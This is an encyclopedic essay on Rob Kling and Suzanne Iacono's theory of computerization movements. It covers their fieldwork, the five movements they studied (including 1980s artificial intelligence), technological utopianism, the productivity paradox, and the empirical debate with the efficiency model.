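# Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono's theory of computerization movements

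## The question Kling and Iacono asked and the sociology they used

A computerization movement is a loosely organized collective effort whose advocates treat computer-based systems as a means to a new social order. Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono, who worked together at the University of California, Irvine, introduced the term in 1988 to help explain why computing was spreading so quickly through American offices, schools and homes. They counted artificial intelligence among these movements, and later the Internet. By computerization they meant buying machines, fitting them into an organization's work, and settling how much to spend, who controls the equipment and who has the skills to run it.

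American organizations had spent enormous sums on computers by the 1980s, but nobody could say with much confidence what they had gained. In *Computing and Social Change*, the sociologists Gimlin and Rule (1996) quote a 1987 review in which Franke put computer equipment at a third of American industry's investment in durable equipment by 1982 and found no conclusive evidence that it was profitable. Two surveys of large companies did find good returns, but they came out in 1993, well after Kling and Iacono had posed their question.

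Kling and Iacono wanted to know where buyers' confidence in computers came from, if not from results. Most people saw no puzzle, because the industry was selling useful machines that got cheaper every year, and managers bought them wherever a computer could do a job for less than clerks could. In this efficiency model, as Gimlin and Rule describe it, many decision-makers act independently, and each weighs the costs and benefits of computing against those of the alternatives. Weak evidence of a payoff does not refute the model, since managers can miscalculate and the gains from a new technology can take years to show, but it does make the buyers' confidence harder to understand.

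Kling and Iacono included economics in their explanation of computerization. In a passage of their 1988 article that Gimlin and Rule reproduce, they write that "part of the drive is economic, and part is ideological." They grant that computer makers persuade people to automate and are sometimes involved in particular purchases, but deny that vendors alone could have produced so broad a mobilization.

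### Irvine and PRINTCO

Kling came to the subject from artificial intelligence. The obituary *Rob Kling* (Haigh, 2003) recounts that he wrote his Stanford doctorate on reasoning by analogy before turning to the place of computers in society. According to *Rob Kling and the Irvine School* (King, 2004), he moved to Irvine in 1973 on the understanding that he could study the social side of computing. He soon joined a large study of computers in city governments.

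Kraemer (2004), who led that study, recalls its origins in *Rob Kling Remembered*. He had helped with a $30 million federal program that paid six cities to build model information systems. When he and his colleagues visited the cities that had lost the competition, they found some of them doing better with computers than the winners. This discovery led to the study, and the team sent questionnaires to city executives, whose answers were uniformly favorable to computing. The answers of some 2,500 city staff were also favorable on the whole.

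Kling did not believe the favorable answers people gave on paper. In his own interviews he pressed people on what exactly they liked about their computers and what gave them trouble, and their answers were less favorable. He came to suspect that on paper they were repeating what they had read in the popular press, though this was hard to test. Kraemer remembers feeling at times that Kling was "badgering the witness," and a persistent interviewer can probably draw complaints out of a contented employee. Still, Kling's suspicion that people got their opinions of their own computers from outside the workplace anticipated part of the later theory.

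Kling had stronger evidence from Chattanooga, Tennessee, which he visited in 1974 and wrote about under the name "Riverville." The city had a much-praised system for tracking welfare clients from one agency to another so that none would be lost between them. IBM had published a glowing brief about it. King reports that Kling found the system worked as designed but social workers hardly used it. The agencies saw a shared system as a threat to their independence, which they could protect simply by ignoring the system.

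Iacono joined Kling's next project, on everyday computer use, as a graduate student. Most studies of a computer system stopped once it was running. Kling and Iacono then asked who steers a system afterwards, in *The Politics of Efficiency* (1984). Their case was PRINTCO, a medium-sized manufacturing firm where several departments shared a complex computerized system for controlling inventory. The firm was profitable and growing fast, and it had relied on the system for six years. Yet several attempts to improve the system, including a major software conversion, had failed.

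A coalition of manufacturing managers dominated computing at PRINTCO and kept its position through a series of campaigns. Each campaign had a structural side, which concerned the standing arrangements for who got programmers' time, terminals, useful reports, training, and a say in what the programmers did next. There was never enough of these for every department, so a group that secured favorable arrangements left less for the others. Each enhancement built on the last, until changing direction could cost too much to consider. The campaigns also had an ideological side. The managers offered their colleagues a view of the company in which these arrangements made sense, and once people took the system for granted as the way to coordinate work, opponents had little basis for challenging it.

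Some of the coalition's campaigns failed, and in one period it gave up a good deal of control over computing in what Kling and Iacono call a local "micro-revolution." When it saw how much it had given up, it quickly took the control back.

Kling and Iacono took the managers' efficiency argument seriously, since the coalition tied its bids for control to policies that could make the firm more efficient. But they doubted that efficiency was the only motive, because the managers tried so few methods. People intent only on cutting waste would presumably experiment with many, and these managers kept to a narrow range that mostly relied on their own inventory system. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a manager may favor a familiar tool for innocent reasons. Kling and Iacono concluded that the efficiency argument was genuine and was also "an acceptable rationale for leveraging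 organizational influence." Four years later they gave a similar two-part account of computing in the country as a whole.

A study of one firm can show managers winning their colleagues over with talk of efficiency, but it cannot show why the colleagues found that talk persuasive. A manufacturing manager reads the trade press, attends meetings of a professional association and hires graduates who have learned that modern firms run on computers. Kling and Iacono came to describe computerization as part of "social worlds that extend beyond the confines of any particular organization," a phrase quoted in *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements* (Hara and Rosenbaum, 2007).

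Kling's reading also helped him connect what he saw inside organizations with the way a whole society talked about computers. He had long drawn on symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people work out the meaning of things in their dealings with one another. The school suited close observation of office life, but its members had also spent decades studying social movements, as Robbin and Day point out in *On Rob Kling*.

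Kling and Iacono could use much of the PRINTCO vocabulary, including ideology, legitimacy and the mobilization of support, unchanged at a larger scale. The idea of a coalition was harder to transfer. Managers at one firm know each other and have a common stake, but a teacher who champions classroom computers and a banker who wants an automated office may never meet. Kling and Iacono needed a reason to treat such people as part of one collective effort.

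### What they took from the study of social movements

Kling and Iacono drew on Herbert Blumer, the American sociologist who coined the term "symbolic interactionism." Blumer saw a social movement as a collective enterprise that acquires organization, leaders, customs and a division of labor as it develops, until it has "a culture" and "a new scheme of life." In the American temperance movement, for example, scattered local protests against drink had grown by the late nineteenth century into a national women's union with a famous president, Frances Willard, a pledge that members signed and a white ribbon that they wore.

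Kling and Iacono chose Blumer's definition of a social movement because it was broad, and narrower ones would have excluded much that mattered in computing. The advocates of computing were often professors, managers and engineers in comfortable jobs, rather than the aggrieved protesters people usually associate with movements. In *Computerization Movements as a Frame for E-Government Studies*, Davenport and Horton say one of the theory's merits is that it doesn't tie social movements to grievance and resistance, as older accounts did. Under the theory, a movement can also begin when interests converge and a group sees an advantage.

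That breadth makes the term less precise. Gimlin and Rule think "collective behavior" is more exact than "social movement" for what Kling and Iacono describe. They see it as a diffuse enthusiasm that spreads from person to person and resists being tested against evidence. If that were all it was, "movement" would indeed be too strong a word.

In a 1977 article, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that discontent alone explains little about when a movement grows. A movement also needs money, labor and a means of reaching the public, and it needs organizations to gather these resources. Families had suffered from drink for generations before the Anti-Saloon League, which took collections in Protestant churches and employed salaried staff, made temperance a force in elections. In computing, Kling and Iacono assigned this role to movement organizations, such as professional associations, which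 raise money, hold meetings, educate the public and supply leaders whose prestige lends credibility to the cause. Gimlin and Rule's term does not cover these organizations. Researchers can check this part of the theory most easily, since associations leave membership lists and budgets.

David Snow and his colleagues supplied the idea of framing in 1986. Framing means giving events a shared meaning, so that people come to see a situation as a problem and the movement's remedy as the solution. Willard called votes for women "home protection," a way for mothers to keep liquor away from their families, and so appealed to churchgoers who cared little for women's rights as such. Similarly, when someone describes a slow office full of paper as waiting for automation, the people who work there come to see the office as having a problem that a computer would solve.

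Framing became prominent in the theory only in 2001, when Iacono and Kling drew on Snow's work to describe a struggle over "the production and counter-production of ideas and meanings," in which opponents of a technology frame it too. Iacono and Kling set aside whether advocates could back up their claims and asked how those claims helped very different groups make sense of a technology for their own purposes. The theory can therefore explain a claim's appeal equally well whether the claim turns out to be true or false, but it cannot by itself show whether a particular computer system was worth buying.

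### The four texts

Kling and Iacono set out the theory in an article and three book chapters. Kling is listed first on the earlier two and Iacono on the later two.

| Year | Title and place | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | *The Mobilization of Support for Computerization: The Role of Computerization Movements*, in the journal *Social Problems* | The concept itself, which they applied to five movements |
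| 1995 | *Computerization Movements and the Mobilization of Support for Computerization*, in the book *Ecologies of Knowledge* | An updated version of the 1988 argument, with a list of five beliefs that advocates share |
| 1996 | *Computerization Movements and Tales of Technological Utopianism*, in the second edition of Kling's *Computerization and Controversy* | A closer look at the utopian stories advocates tell, and at computer networking |
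| 2001 | *Computerization Movements: The Rise of the Internet and Distant Forms of Work*, in the book *Information Technology and Organizational Transformation* | The Internet as a movement, and an account of how framing, public discourse and practice in organizations fit together |

Scholars often cite the 1995 chapter as a 1994 text and the 2001 chapter as a 1998 text, because earlier versions were in circulation. Hara and Rosenbaum credit the concept itself to four articles from the 1990s, although their reference list includes the 1988 article, which has the term in its title. Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014) correctly date the concept to 1988 in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*.

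*Computerization Movements and Technology Diffusion*, a collection that Margaret Elliott and Kenneth Kraemer edited after Kling's death in 2003, reprints two of the four originals. Tonkin, in *Book Review*, describes the first reprint as the 1988 article but lists it under the title of the 1995 chapter, so readers may want to check which one it is.

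## Kling and Iacono's case that social movements spread computing

In a passage of their 1988 article that Gimlin and Rule quote, Kling and Iacono argue that over the previous twenty years computerization movements had "helped set the stage on which the computer industry expanded." They never denied that the industry was large and persuasive, but they were interested in what happened before the sale. An IBM salesman could call on a manager who already believed that a modern organization needed computers, and often someone outside IBM had convinced the manager of this.

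The process starts when advocates of a technology form movement organizations. In a passage of their 1996 chapter that Hara and Rosenbaum quote, Iacono and Kling add that these organizations interpret events for outsiders by "amplifying current problems" and emphasizing the advantages of a transformed society. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, for example, was founded in 1979 and held its first national conference in 1980, so managers curious about artificial intelligence soon had a place to hear from experts.

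An association mostly reaches people who already care about its subject. Popular writers and academics reach many more, and Kling and Iacono name three: the futurist Alvin Toffler, the forecaster John Naisbitt and the sociologist Daniel Bell. These writers supplied "organizing rationales," such as the idea that America was turning into an "information society." Organizations as different as a school board and a bank can both say they are buying computers to prepare for the information society. This rationale gives neither a reason to stop, so Kling and Iacono wrote of "unbounded computerization."

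Journalists and conference speakers then spread the vision to people who have never read Toffler. Kling (1994), in *Reading "All About" Computerization*, described how newspapers, popular books and advertisements bring phrases like "computer revolution" and "knowledge worker" into ordinary language. Such phrases no longer sound like opinions by the time managers use them in budget meetings.

A manager deciding whether to buy a computer system has to estimate benefits that few firms have measured, and will probably rely on trade magazines, conferences and colleagues at other companies. The manager can therefore weigh costs and benefits carefully and still be influenced by a computerization movement, because the movement shaped the estimate of the benefits. This version of the theory is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require managers to be gullible, but it is also hard to test because the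 same purchase fits the efficiency model.

Kling and Iacono argued that vendors encourage this drive with advertising, exhibits and sales calls but did not create it. They thought the movements' advocates had done as much as the industry's marketing staff to fan the "ideological flames."

### The five movements

Kling and Iacono applied the idea to five movements, each of which promoted one technology or use. Several flourished in city halls, schools and homes, where profit was not the goal. The efficiency model can be stretched to cover these places, because schools also want good results for their money, but the influence of a larger vision is easier to see there.

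Advocates of urban information systems wanted city departments to pool their records so that officials could plan for the city as a whole. The Urban and Regional Information Systems Association gave them a national meeting place from the 1960s. The federal program of model city systems, which Kraemer had helped with, had the same aim.

Promoters of office automation promised that linked machines would take over much of the work of typing, filing and passing messages. As late as 1989, the information systems scholars Straub and Wetherbe pictured the office of the late 1990s as full of intelligent devices that would speak and listen to the staff, which Kling thought sounded like a spaceship with a crew of robots.

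The best-known advocate of instructional computing was Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who wanted children to learn mathematics by programming in a simple language called Logo. Kling, citing the 1988 article, complained that enthusiasts for computers in schools overlooked crowded classes, mediocre teachers and the effort schools put into regimenting students.

Personal computing developed among hobbyists who were active before most of the industry existed. They wanted individuals to own computers, which until then had belonged to institutions. Members of the Homebrew Computer Club began meeting in a California garage in 1975, and Steve Wozniak showed them the first Apple computer.

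Artificial intelligence attracted the most ambitious promises. Two of its leading promoters in the 1980s were the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They named their book *The Fifth Generation* after a Japanese government project, begun in 1982, to build a new class of computers for artificial intelligence. They placed great hopes in expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a disease. They urged the United States to answer Japan with its own national effort. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency started Strategic Computing, a large program whose goals included a self-driving vehicle.

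Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined artificial intelligence at work in medicine, library searches, home life and help for the elderly. Kling pointed out that they embraced the word "utopian" at the end of their book. They compared their goal to Adam Smith's "universal opulent society," in which plenty would free people from dependence on others. In 1991 John Sculley, a former chairman of Apple, made a similar case for education, arguing that artificial intelligence, simulation and hypermedia (documents joined by links) could transform America as printing had transformed Renaissance Europe. Kling replied that the Renaissance was a bloody period and Sculley had made it sound peaceful.

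University computer science departments, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency, had to justify spending large sums on computing research. Kling expected their efforts to help keep up the demand for books and articles about how computers would change society.

Kling wrote that Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* described how the systems might work under ideal conditions but ignored the social conditions in which people would probably use them. His objection was not that the programs would fail. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, is a good example of the difference between performing well and being used. In a blind test, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own faculty, yet doctors never adopted it in ordinary practice. A consultation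 could take half an hour of typing, and few hospital wards had a computer that could run the program.

The promoters of artificial intelligence complicate Kling and Iacono's claim about vendors. Feigenbaum helped found companies that sold expert systems, and Sculley had run one of the largest computer makers. The movement is hard to separate from the industry when the same people supply the vision and sell the product.

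### Five shared beliefs

The 1995 chapter lists five beliefs common to the movements, and Hara and Rosenbaum reprint the list. The promoters of artificial intelligence expressed some of these beliefs more openly than others.

1. Computers are central to a reformed world. Feigenbaum and McCorduck fit this description exactly, since they expected reasoning machines to bring plenty, and plenty to bring freedom.
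2. Better computers can reform society further. A promoter of artificial intelligence could treat each generation of machines as grounds for funding the next. Kling noticed a related habit among utopian writers, who proposed to solve the problems that a technology caused with more technology. His example was the enthusiasm for "smart cars" over smart drivers.
3. More computing is better than less, and no principle limits where it belongs. Toffler predicted that "tiny chips of congealed intelligence" would become part of nearly everything people make and use.
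4. Nobody loses from computerization. Advocates rarely needed to state this outright, because a universally opulent society has room for everyone. But the maker of an expert system takes a specialist's knowledge and puts it in a program that a less specialized worker can use, so the specialist has something to fear.
5. Uncooperative people are the main obstacle. Someone who held this belief would conclude that the doctors who passed over MYCIN were stubborn. Kling's fieldwork in Chattanooga had taught him to look for other reasons.

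The beliefs also support one another. If a system disappoints its buyers, an advocate can tell them to wait for a better model or blame the staff, so the disappointment does not count against computing itself. This helps explain how confidence in computing could survive the weak evidence of a payoff in the 1980s. However, the list describes a body of writing better than it describes any one person. An engineer could work hard for office automation without holding all five beliefs.

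### Utopian writing and the alternatives

Kling and Iacono called this outlook technological utopianism. In his 1994 essay, Kling explains that writers are technological utopians when they treat the use of some particular technology as the key to a much better society. A marvelous gadget, such as a pocket computer that understands speech, is not utopian in this sense. In an earlier version of the essay, Kling (1990) adds that the favored technologies change from one era to the next, but the assumption that the right ones will make a society harmonious and prosperous does not.

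Kling found the same way of thinking in ordinary journalism. In 1989 Frank Derfler reviewed office software that finds a time for a meeting by checking everyone's electronic calendar. Derfler saw that the software was "utterly useless" unless people kept their calendars current. He recommended programs that pop up on the screen while a person is doing something else, so that updating the calendar would be less trouble, but he did not ask why people might not want to update it.

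Jonathan Grudin, who studied calendar software in the same year, found that it suited managers, who often called meetings and had secretaries to keep their calendars. Professionals without secretaries had to do the extra work themselves, largely for the managers' benefit. Grudin could therefore explain why calendars were left empty without assuming that anyone was being difficult.

Kling classed Grudin's study as social realism, one of three empirical kinds of writing he preferred. Social realists report in detail how people use computers in real settings. In one such study, Sheingold, Hawkins and Char watched children program in Logo and saw two girls divide the job so that one solved the problem and the other typed. The girls got the work done, but the typist presumably learned less mathematics than Papert would have hoped.

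Kling's other two kinds of empirical work were social theory and analytical reduction. Social theorists develop concepts that apply beyond a single setting. Kling's own "web models," for instance, treat a computer system as inseparable from the skills, support staff and past commitments around it. In analytical reduction, researchers examine a few factors closely. Kling and Iacono did this when they compared rational decision-making, organizational drift and partisan politics as explanations for how a complex inventory system had developed.

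Kling used Hiltz (1988) as a quantitative example of analytical reduction. The study is also useful to the theory of computerization movements, although he did not present it that way. Hiltz gave questionnaires to users of four computer conferencing systems before and after a period of use. For all four systems, the strongest correlate of improved productivity was whether people had expected an improvement beforehand. If movements create such expectations, they may influence how well a system seems to work as well as whether anyone buys it. But Hiltz measured productivity by asking the users, and those who expected an improvement may have reported one whether or not it occurred.

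Kling wanted to keep utopian writing because he thought it helped people explore the limits of the possible, whereas social realists often stayed too close to the present to see far ahead. In the 1940s the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized machine for searching vast archives. His vision inspired Douglas Engelbart, whose team at the Stanford Research Institute later designed a system with a mouse and hypertext. Kling remarked in the 1990 version that the team seemed to have done little to help its intended professional users solve practical problems. Even so, many people eventually used the team's designs.

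### Why no general opposition formed

Toffler was hopeful about computers, but other writers expected almost any form of computerization to make life worse. Kling called them technological anti-utopians. One was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who feared that historians would come to rely on a newspaper's data bank until nothing outside it counted as fact. Another, Abbe Mowshowitz, predicted that office automation would subject clerks to factory discipline and gradually reduce professionals' autonomy.

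Kling and Iacono found no general countermovement, meaning organized opposition to computing as such. The anti-utopian critics were few in the United States, and as writers they offered readers little to join. Kling also worried that they could encourage despair and inaction by describing the harm as virtually certain.

Organized opposition to particular uses of computers usually came from groups mainly concerned with other issues. Civil liberties groups objected when government agencies matched personal records from different files. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, called in 1983 for a ban on computer work at home, where clerks would be hard to organize and protect. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of alarm about nuclear war, argued that nobody could trust the software for a proposed missile defense.

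None of these groups had much reason to oppose computers in general. The members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility made their living from computers, and many systems benefited people whom critics would not want to offend. The journalist David Burnham, for example, criticized a government system that matched federal and state records to find parents avoiding child support. Kling noted that Burnham never suggested the system had any redeeming value, though a parent waiting for the money would surely have seen some. The opponents therefore stayed divided by subject, while advocates of very different technologies could all appeal to the idea of an information society.

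### The Internet and distant work

In their 2001 chapter on the Internet, Iacono and Kling treated "internetworking," the linking of computer networks, as a general movement, one that promotes computing across a whole society. Its supporters extended well beyond the computer industry. In 2000, Kling noted strong symbolic support for the new technologies from the Clinton–Gore White House and enthusiasm in business.

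Kling and Iacono also wanted to show more exactly how talk about a technology affects what people do at work. Their account has three parts: technological action frames, public discourse and organizational practices.

A technological action frame is a shared understanding of what a technology is for. Iacono and Kling adapted the idea from Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch sociologist of technology. People who share a frame agree on which problems the technology addresses, which solutions are acceptable and what it means for the technology to work. They also share practical know-how and favorite examples. Distant work, the chapter's main subject besides the Internet, illustrates how frames can differ. Managers who see distance as the problem and a network as the solution will probably say that working from home succeeds when reports arrive on time. A supervisor who thinks that people learn their jobs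 by overhearing colleagues may call the same arrangement a failure.

Public discourse about a technology draws on frames. It includes what journalists, executives, officials and researchers say and write. Tonkin quotes claims of the kind Iacono and Kling examined, including the promise that "distance will be overcome." A company may take that promise to mean cheaper offices, a parent more time at home, and a city official less traffic.

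Discourse in turn influences organizational practices, or what people do with the technology in their own settings. An executive who has read that distance no longer matters may start a work-from-home program. Employees then have to make it work with the equipment they have, under supervisors who may prefer to see them in person, and they may worry about missing a promotion. The resulting program can be quite different from the ones described in magazines.

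Iacono and Kling warned that frames and discourse can "misrepresent actual practice for long periods of time." Kling's 1994 essay suggests some reasons. Utopian writers mostly describe the future, so a disappointing present doesn't prove them wrong. Most are technologists or journalists who champion a technology or its makers, and careful studies of its use attract fewer readers. *Computerization and social transformations* draws on case studies from welfare agencies, accounting, manufacturing and other fields. The article notes that magazines constantly talk of "revolution," while careful researchers often have trouble finding the social changes.

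In 1980 Toffler promoted the "electronic cottage," a home where people would do their jobs by computer. In 2007 Hara and Rosenbaum still counted telecommuting among the unsuccessful computerization movements, along with the videophone and interactive television, because few people had adopted it despite commercial interest. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices in 2020, millions of people began working from home within weeks and met their colleagues by video. Many already had the equipment they needed, so enthusiasts such as Toffler had probably misjudged what employers would do more than what the technology could do.

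## The rival case that computing spreads because it pays

Employers did not need a social movement to persuade them to switch to video meetings in 2020, since many would otherwise have had to stop work. Supporters of the efficiency model think most computer purchases have similarly practical reasons. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) point out in a draft of *Computing Productivity* that the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 20 percent or more a year for several decades. At that rate, computing would have spread steadily even if nobody had written about an information society.

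A manager who buys a bad system by mistake can get rid of it, and a firm that keeps buying bad systems will lose business to its competitors. So, on the whole, computers should make money for the firms that buy them.

### The productivity paradox

For years economists could not find evidence that computing paid off. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, gives figures for the slowdown Solow had in mind. Labor productivity in American business outside farming grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 but by only 1.1 percent from 1973 to 1996. Yet by the late 1980s firms were spending about half of their capital budgets on computers and telecommunications. Economists called this mismatch the productivity paradox.

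Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1993), in *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, thought earlier researchers had worked with too little data. Loveman, for example, had found in 1988 that information technology added nothing to output. But his data came from only 20 companies between 1978 and 1982, and his estimated return had a margin of error of more than 300 percent. In most of the older data, computers also made up only about 1 percent of firms' expenses, so an unusually good or bad year could easily hide computers' contribution.

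Brynjolfsson and Hitt used annual surveys of 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991. They assumed that a firm's output depends on its inputs according to a standard formula in economics:

Q = A · Cᵃ · Kᵇ · Sᶜ · Lᵈ

Here Q is output, C is the value of the firm's computers, K is its other capital, S is its spending on computer staff, and L is all its other labor and expenses. A allows for differences between industries and years. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1 percent more computer capital and the same amount of everything else.

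For manufacturers they estimated *a* at 0.0126. Manufacturers' computers were worth only 2.18 percent of a year's output, so the return was 0.0126 divided by 0.0218, or 58 percent. Each extra dollar of computers went with 58 cents of extra output every year. For manufacturing and services together the return was 81 percent.

Computers go out of date quickly, so these gross figures overstate the gain. If a computer lasts only three years, the returns fall to 25 percent for manufacturers and 48 percent for the whole sample, which are still good. Gimlin and Rule summarize a 1993 study of more than 220 large companies in which Lichtenberg similarly found "excess returns" to computers.

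Firms that had a good year may have spent the proceeds on computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to rule this out by using each firm's figures from the year before, which an unexpected jump in sales could not have affected, and got roughly similar estimates. They warn, though, that lasting differences between firms could undermine this check. A well-run firm, for example, may both make more money and buy more computers. They also found the highest returns among firms whose shareholders were doing best.

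Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each firm with itself over time, so that lasting differences in how well firms are run don't affect the result. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) did this for 527 large firms between 1987 and 1994 in the published version of *Computing Productivity*. Firms that added computers earned about a normal return on them over one year, but the contribution of computers was up to five times greater over five to seven years.

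Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the gains take years because a firm has to retrain its staff and change its procedures before it gets the full benefit of a computer. In the 2000 draft, they cite a wholesaler that computerized its inventory and then reorganized how it handled stock. Its productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. Total inventory hardly fell because the firm now carried more kinds of product, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed much of the improvement.

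Delays of this kind could explain the productivity paradox. American productivity growth did recover in the late 1990s, to about twice the average of the previous 25 years. Robert Gordon, another economist, argued that most of the improvement was in the industries that made computers, with little sign of it in those that used them.

By 1999 Kling accepted that computers had made some organizations more productive, but he was struck by how much the results varied. Firms that computerized heavily and organized themselves to suit the technology did better than average, while those that computerized heavily without doing so did worse than firms that had not computerized heavily. An average return of 58 percent is therefore a poor guide for a manager who cannot tell which group the firm will end up in.

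### What each view predicts

Gimlin and Rule tested the efficiency model against several more skeptical theories. Besides Kling and Iacono's, the most important was new institutionalism, a school of organizational sociology. It holds that organizations often adopt practices to look legitimate, not because anyone has shown that the practices make them more efficient. A university may endow professorships and set up a core curriculum partly because the universities it admires have them, and it might not look serious without them. Nobody can easily say whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

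A new institutionalist would expect firms to buy computers for much the same reason. Unlike Kling and Iacono's theory, this explanation requires only that firms copy their peers and try to satisfy their clients, not that anyone believe in a better society.

| | Efficiency model | Kling and Iacono, and new institutionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing | Steady, as managers find more profitable uses | Steady, as firms go on trusting computers or copying one another |
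| Employment | Falls most where firms add the most computing | No consistent change |
| Efficiency | Rises most where firms add the most computing | No consistent change |

Both sides expect computing to grow, so its growth does not favor either. A link between profits and computers does not favor either side, since a successful firm may buy computers, like a handsome lobby, because it can afford them and they make a good impression. Gimlin and Rule ask whether computing is an investment or a form of consumption. To find out, researchers have to follow the same firms for several years and see whether the computers or the profits came first.

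The table makes the two sides look further apart than they are. Kling and Iacono thought the drive to computerize was partly economic, so they would expect some systems to pay. And an economist does not have to expect computers to eliminate jobs. The managers Brynjolfsson and Hitt interviewed wanted to save labor, but they also wanted better quality, more variety, better service and faster responses. Those improvements could attract customers and lead a firm to hire.

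Later evidence suggests that computers can cut some jobs while total employment grows. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) studied American job postings from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. It found that a substantial increase in the use of office software reduced employment in office-support jobs by about 1 percentage point, while total employment rose.

### Gimlin and Rule's test

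Between 1985 and 1987, Rule and his colleagues interviewed owners and managers at 184 private establishments in greater New York, all of which already used computers. Half had 57 employees or fewer. In 1993 and 1994 the researchers tried to interview them again. By then 43 had closed, moved away or become impossible to trace, and another 44 refused or were unavailable, which left 97. Gimlin and Rule excluded 13 that had gone through a merger or similar upheaval, and they lacked sales or staffing figures for others, so their regressions cover 66 establishments.

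They counted each establishment's applications rather than measuring its spending on computers. An application was a separate computing activity with its own software and data, such as word processing or order tracking. They also went through a checklist of 46 tasks that a computer might do, from payroll to typesetting. Between the two rounds of interviews, the average establishment went from 2.6 applications to 4.1 and from 9.1 checklist tasks to 14.1.

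Most managers were sure that computers saved labor. In the second round, 78 percent said they would need at least one more employee without computers, up from 67 percent in the first. Gimlin and Rule expected their figures to confirm the managers' view.

They first predicted each establishment's staff size in 1993 from its staff size in 1985, its sales per employee and its industry. These factors accounted for 90 percent of the variation, and adding four measures of computing raised that to 91 percent. They then did the same for sales per employee, which they used as a stand-in for profitability because few firms would disclose their profits. Adding the computing measures raised the figure from 48 to 50 percent. None of the computing measures was statistically significant in either case. Computing in 1985 also did not help predict which of the original firms would go bankrupt.

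The establishments had added 116 applications and dropped only 3. Gimlin and Rule found it hard to believe that nearly every purchase had been a success, given computing's poor results in the regressions. They concluded that managers either could not tell whether a system had paid off or did not much care.

One less damaging explanation is that, once a firm has paid for its software and trained its staff, a mediocre system may cost so little to keep that even a careful manager would not drop it. Another is that a firm replacing one accounting program with another would probably not count as having dropped an application, because it still did its accounts by computer.

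### A grocery wholesaler and a building contractor

Gimlin and Rule also returned to some establishments for longer interviews, and a few of these clearly supported the efficiency model. At a grocery wholesaler with about 500 employees, some 44 sales representatives used to visit stores with paper order sheets and then telephone the orders in. Each had a fixed time to call, and calls often ran over. Five clerks spent most of their time taking down and typing the orders.

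The wholesaler then gave its representatives hand-held computers, which sent orders to the office over a telephone line at any time before four in the morning. Drivers could collect their lists at 6:30 instead of 10:00, and order errors fell by 40 percent. The equipment cost about $60,000, and the firm eliminated three of the five clerks' jobs, saving more than that every year. Even with maintenance at $1,000 a month, the system would have covered its cost within fifteen months.

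This was easy to work out because the new system did the same job as the old one. The calculation was harder for two restaurants in the sample, which had installed terminals that waiters used to send orders to the kitchen. The terminals reduced arguments between waiters and cooks and stopped waiters from serving free dishes in return for large tips, but they could not pass on a diner's special requests. Nobody at the restaurants could readily have put a price on any of these changes.

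A public works contractor had bought a program for the critical path method, which charts when each part of a building project must be finished. The owner told the researchers that public clients would not accept bids from firms without such a program. The firm's projects at the time were simple enough to plan in one's head or on paper, so the program was a waste of money except that it allowed the firm to bid. The owner thought officials required it so that they could "cover their behinds."

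Over the next few years the firm won larger and more complicated contracts. It hired a civil engineer solely to prepare and update the charts, and the managers found that they could not control costs on the bigger jobs without the charts. The owner said he would now keep the program even if no client asked for it. A researcher who visited only once would have missed either the reason the firm bought the program, which new institutionalism explains, or the reason it kept the program, which the efficiency model explains.

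### How much the null result proves

Gimlin and Rule went too far when they wrote that they saw no way to reconcile their results with the efficiency model. By Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimate for manufacturers, a firm that doubled its computers and changed nothing else would raise its output by about 0.9 percent. This is the same 58 percent return, measured against the firm's total output. Nobody could reliably detect so small a change among 66 establishments in different industries, whose sales per employee varied for many other reasons. The New York study therefore has much the same weakness as Loveman's.

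The gains may also have been delayed, though this is less likely for systems the establishments already had in 1985, which had seven or eight years to produce them. In the regression for sales per employee, the coefficients for computing in 1985 are positive and those for computing in 1993 are negative. Delayed gains would produce this pattern, but chance could too. Gimlin and Rule thought the systems might show clear gains in the longer run.

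Even if computers had no effect on these firms, that would not prove that a social movement had persuaded them to buy computers. The contractor bought the planning program to satisfy a client, as a new institutionalist would expect. He bought a word processor because he thought new technology was "the thing to do," which seems closer to Kling and Iacono's theory. The study did not trace whether this belief came from trade magazines, professional associations or nearby firms, and without that information the two theories fit the regressions equally well.

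High returns do not show that managers knew what they were doing. A manager who bought computers in 1985 could not have read a study published in 1993, and the research available at the time was discouraging. The returns also pose a problem for the efficiency model, because managers who knew that a dollar spent on computers would bring in 58 cents a year should have kept buying until the return fell to that of their other investments. The costs of retraining and reorganization may explain why they did not. These costs are large and are not included in the price of a computer, so the true return was probably lower.

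### Whether AI pays

Most of the recent evidence on AI comes from surveys of executives. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. By then 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

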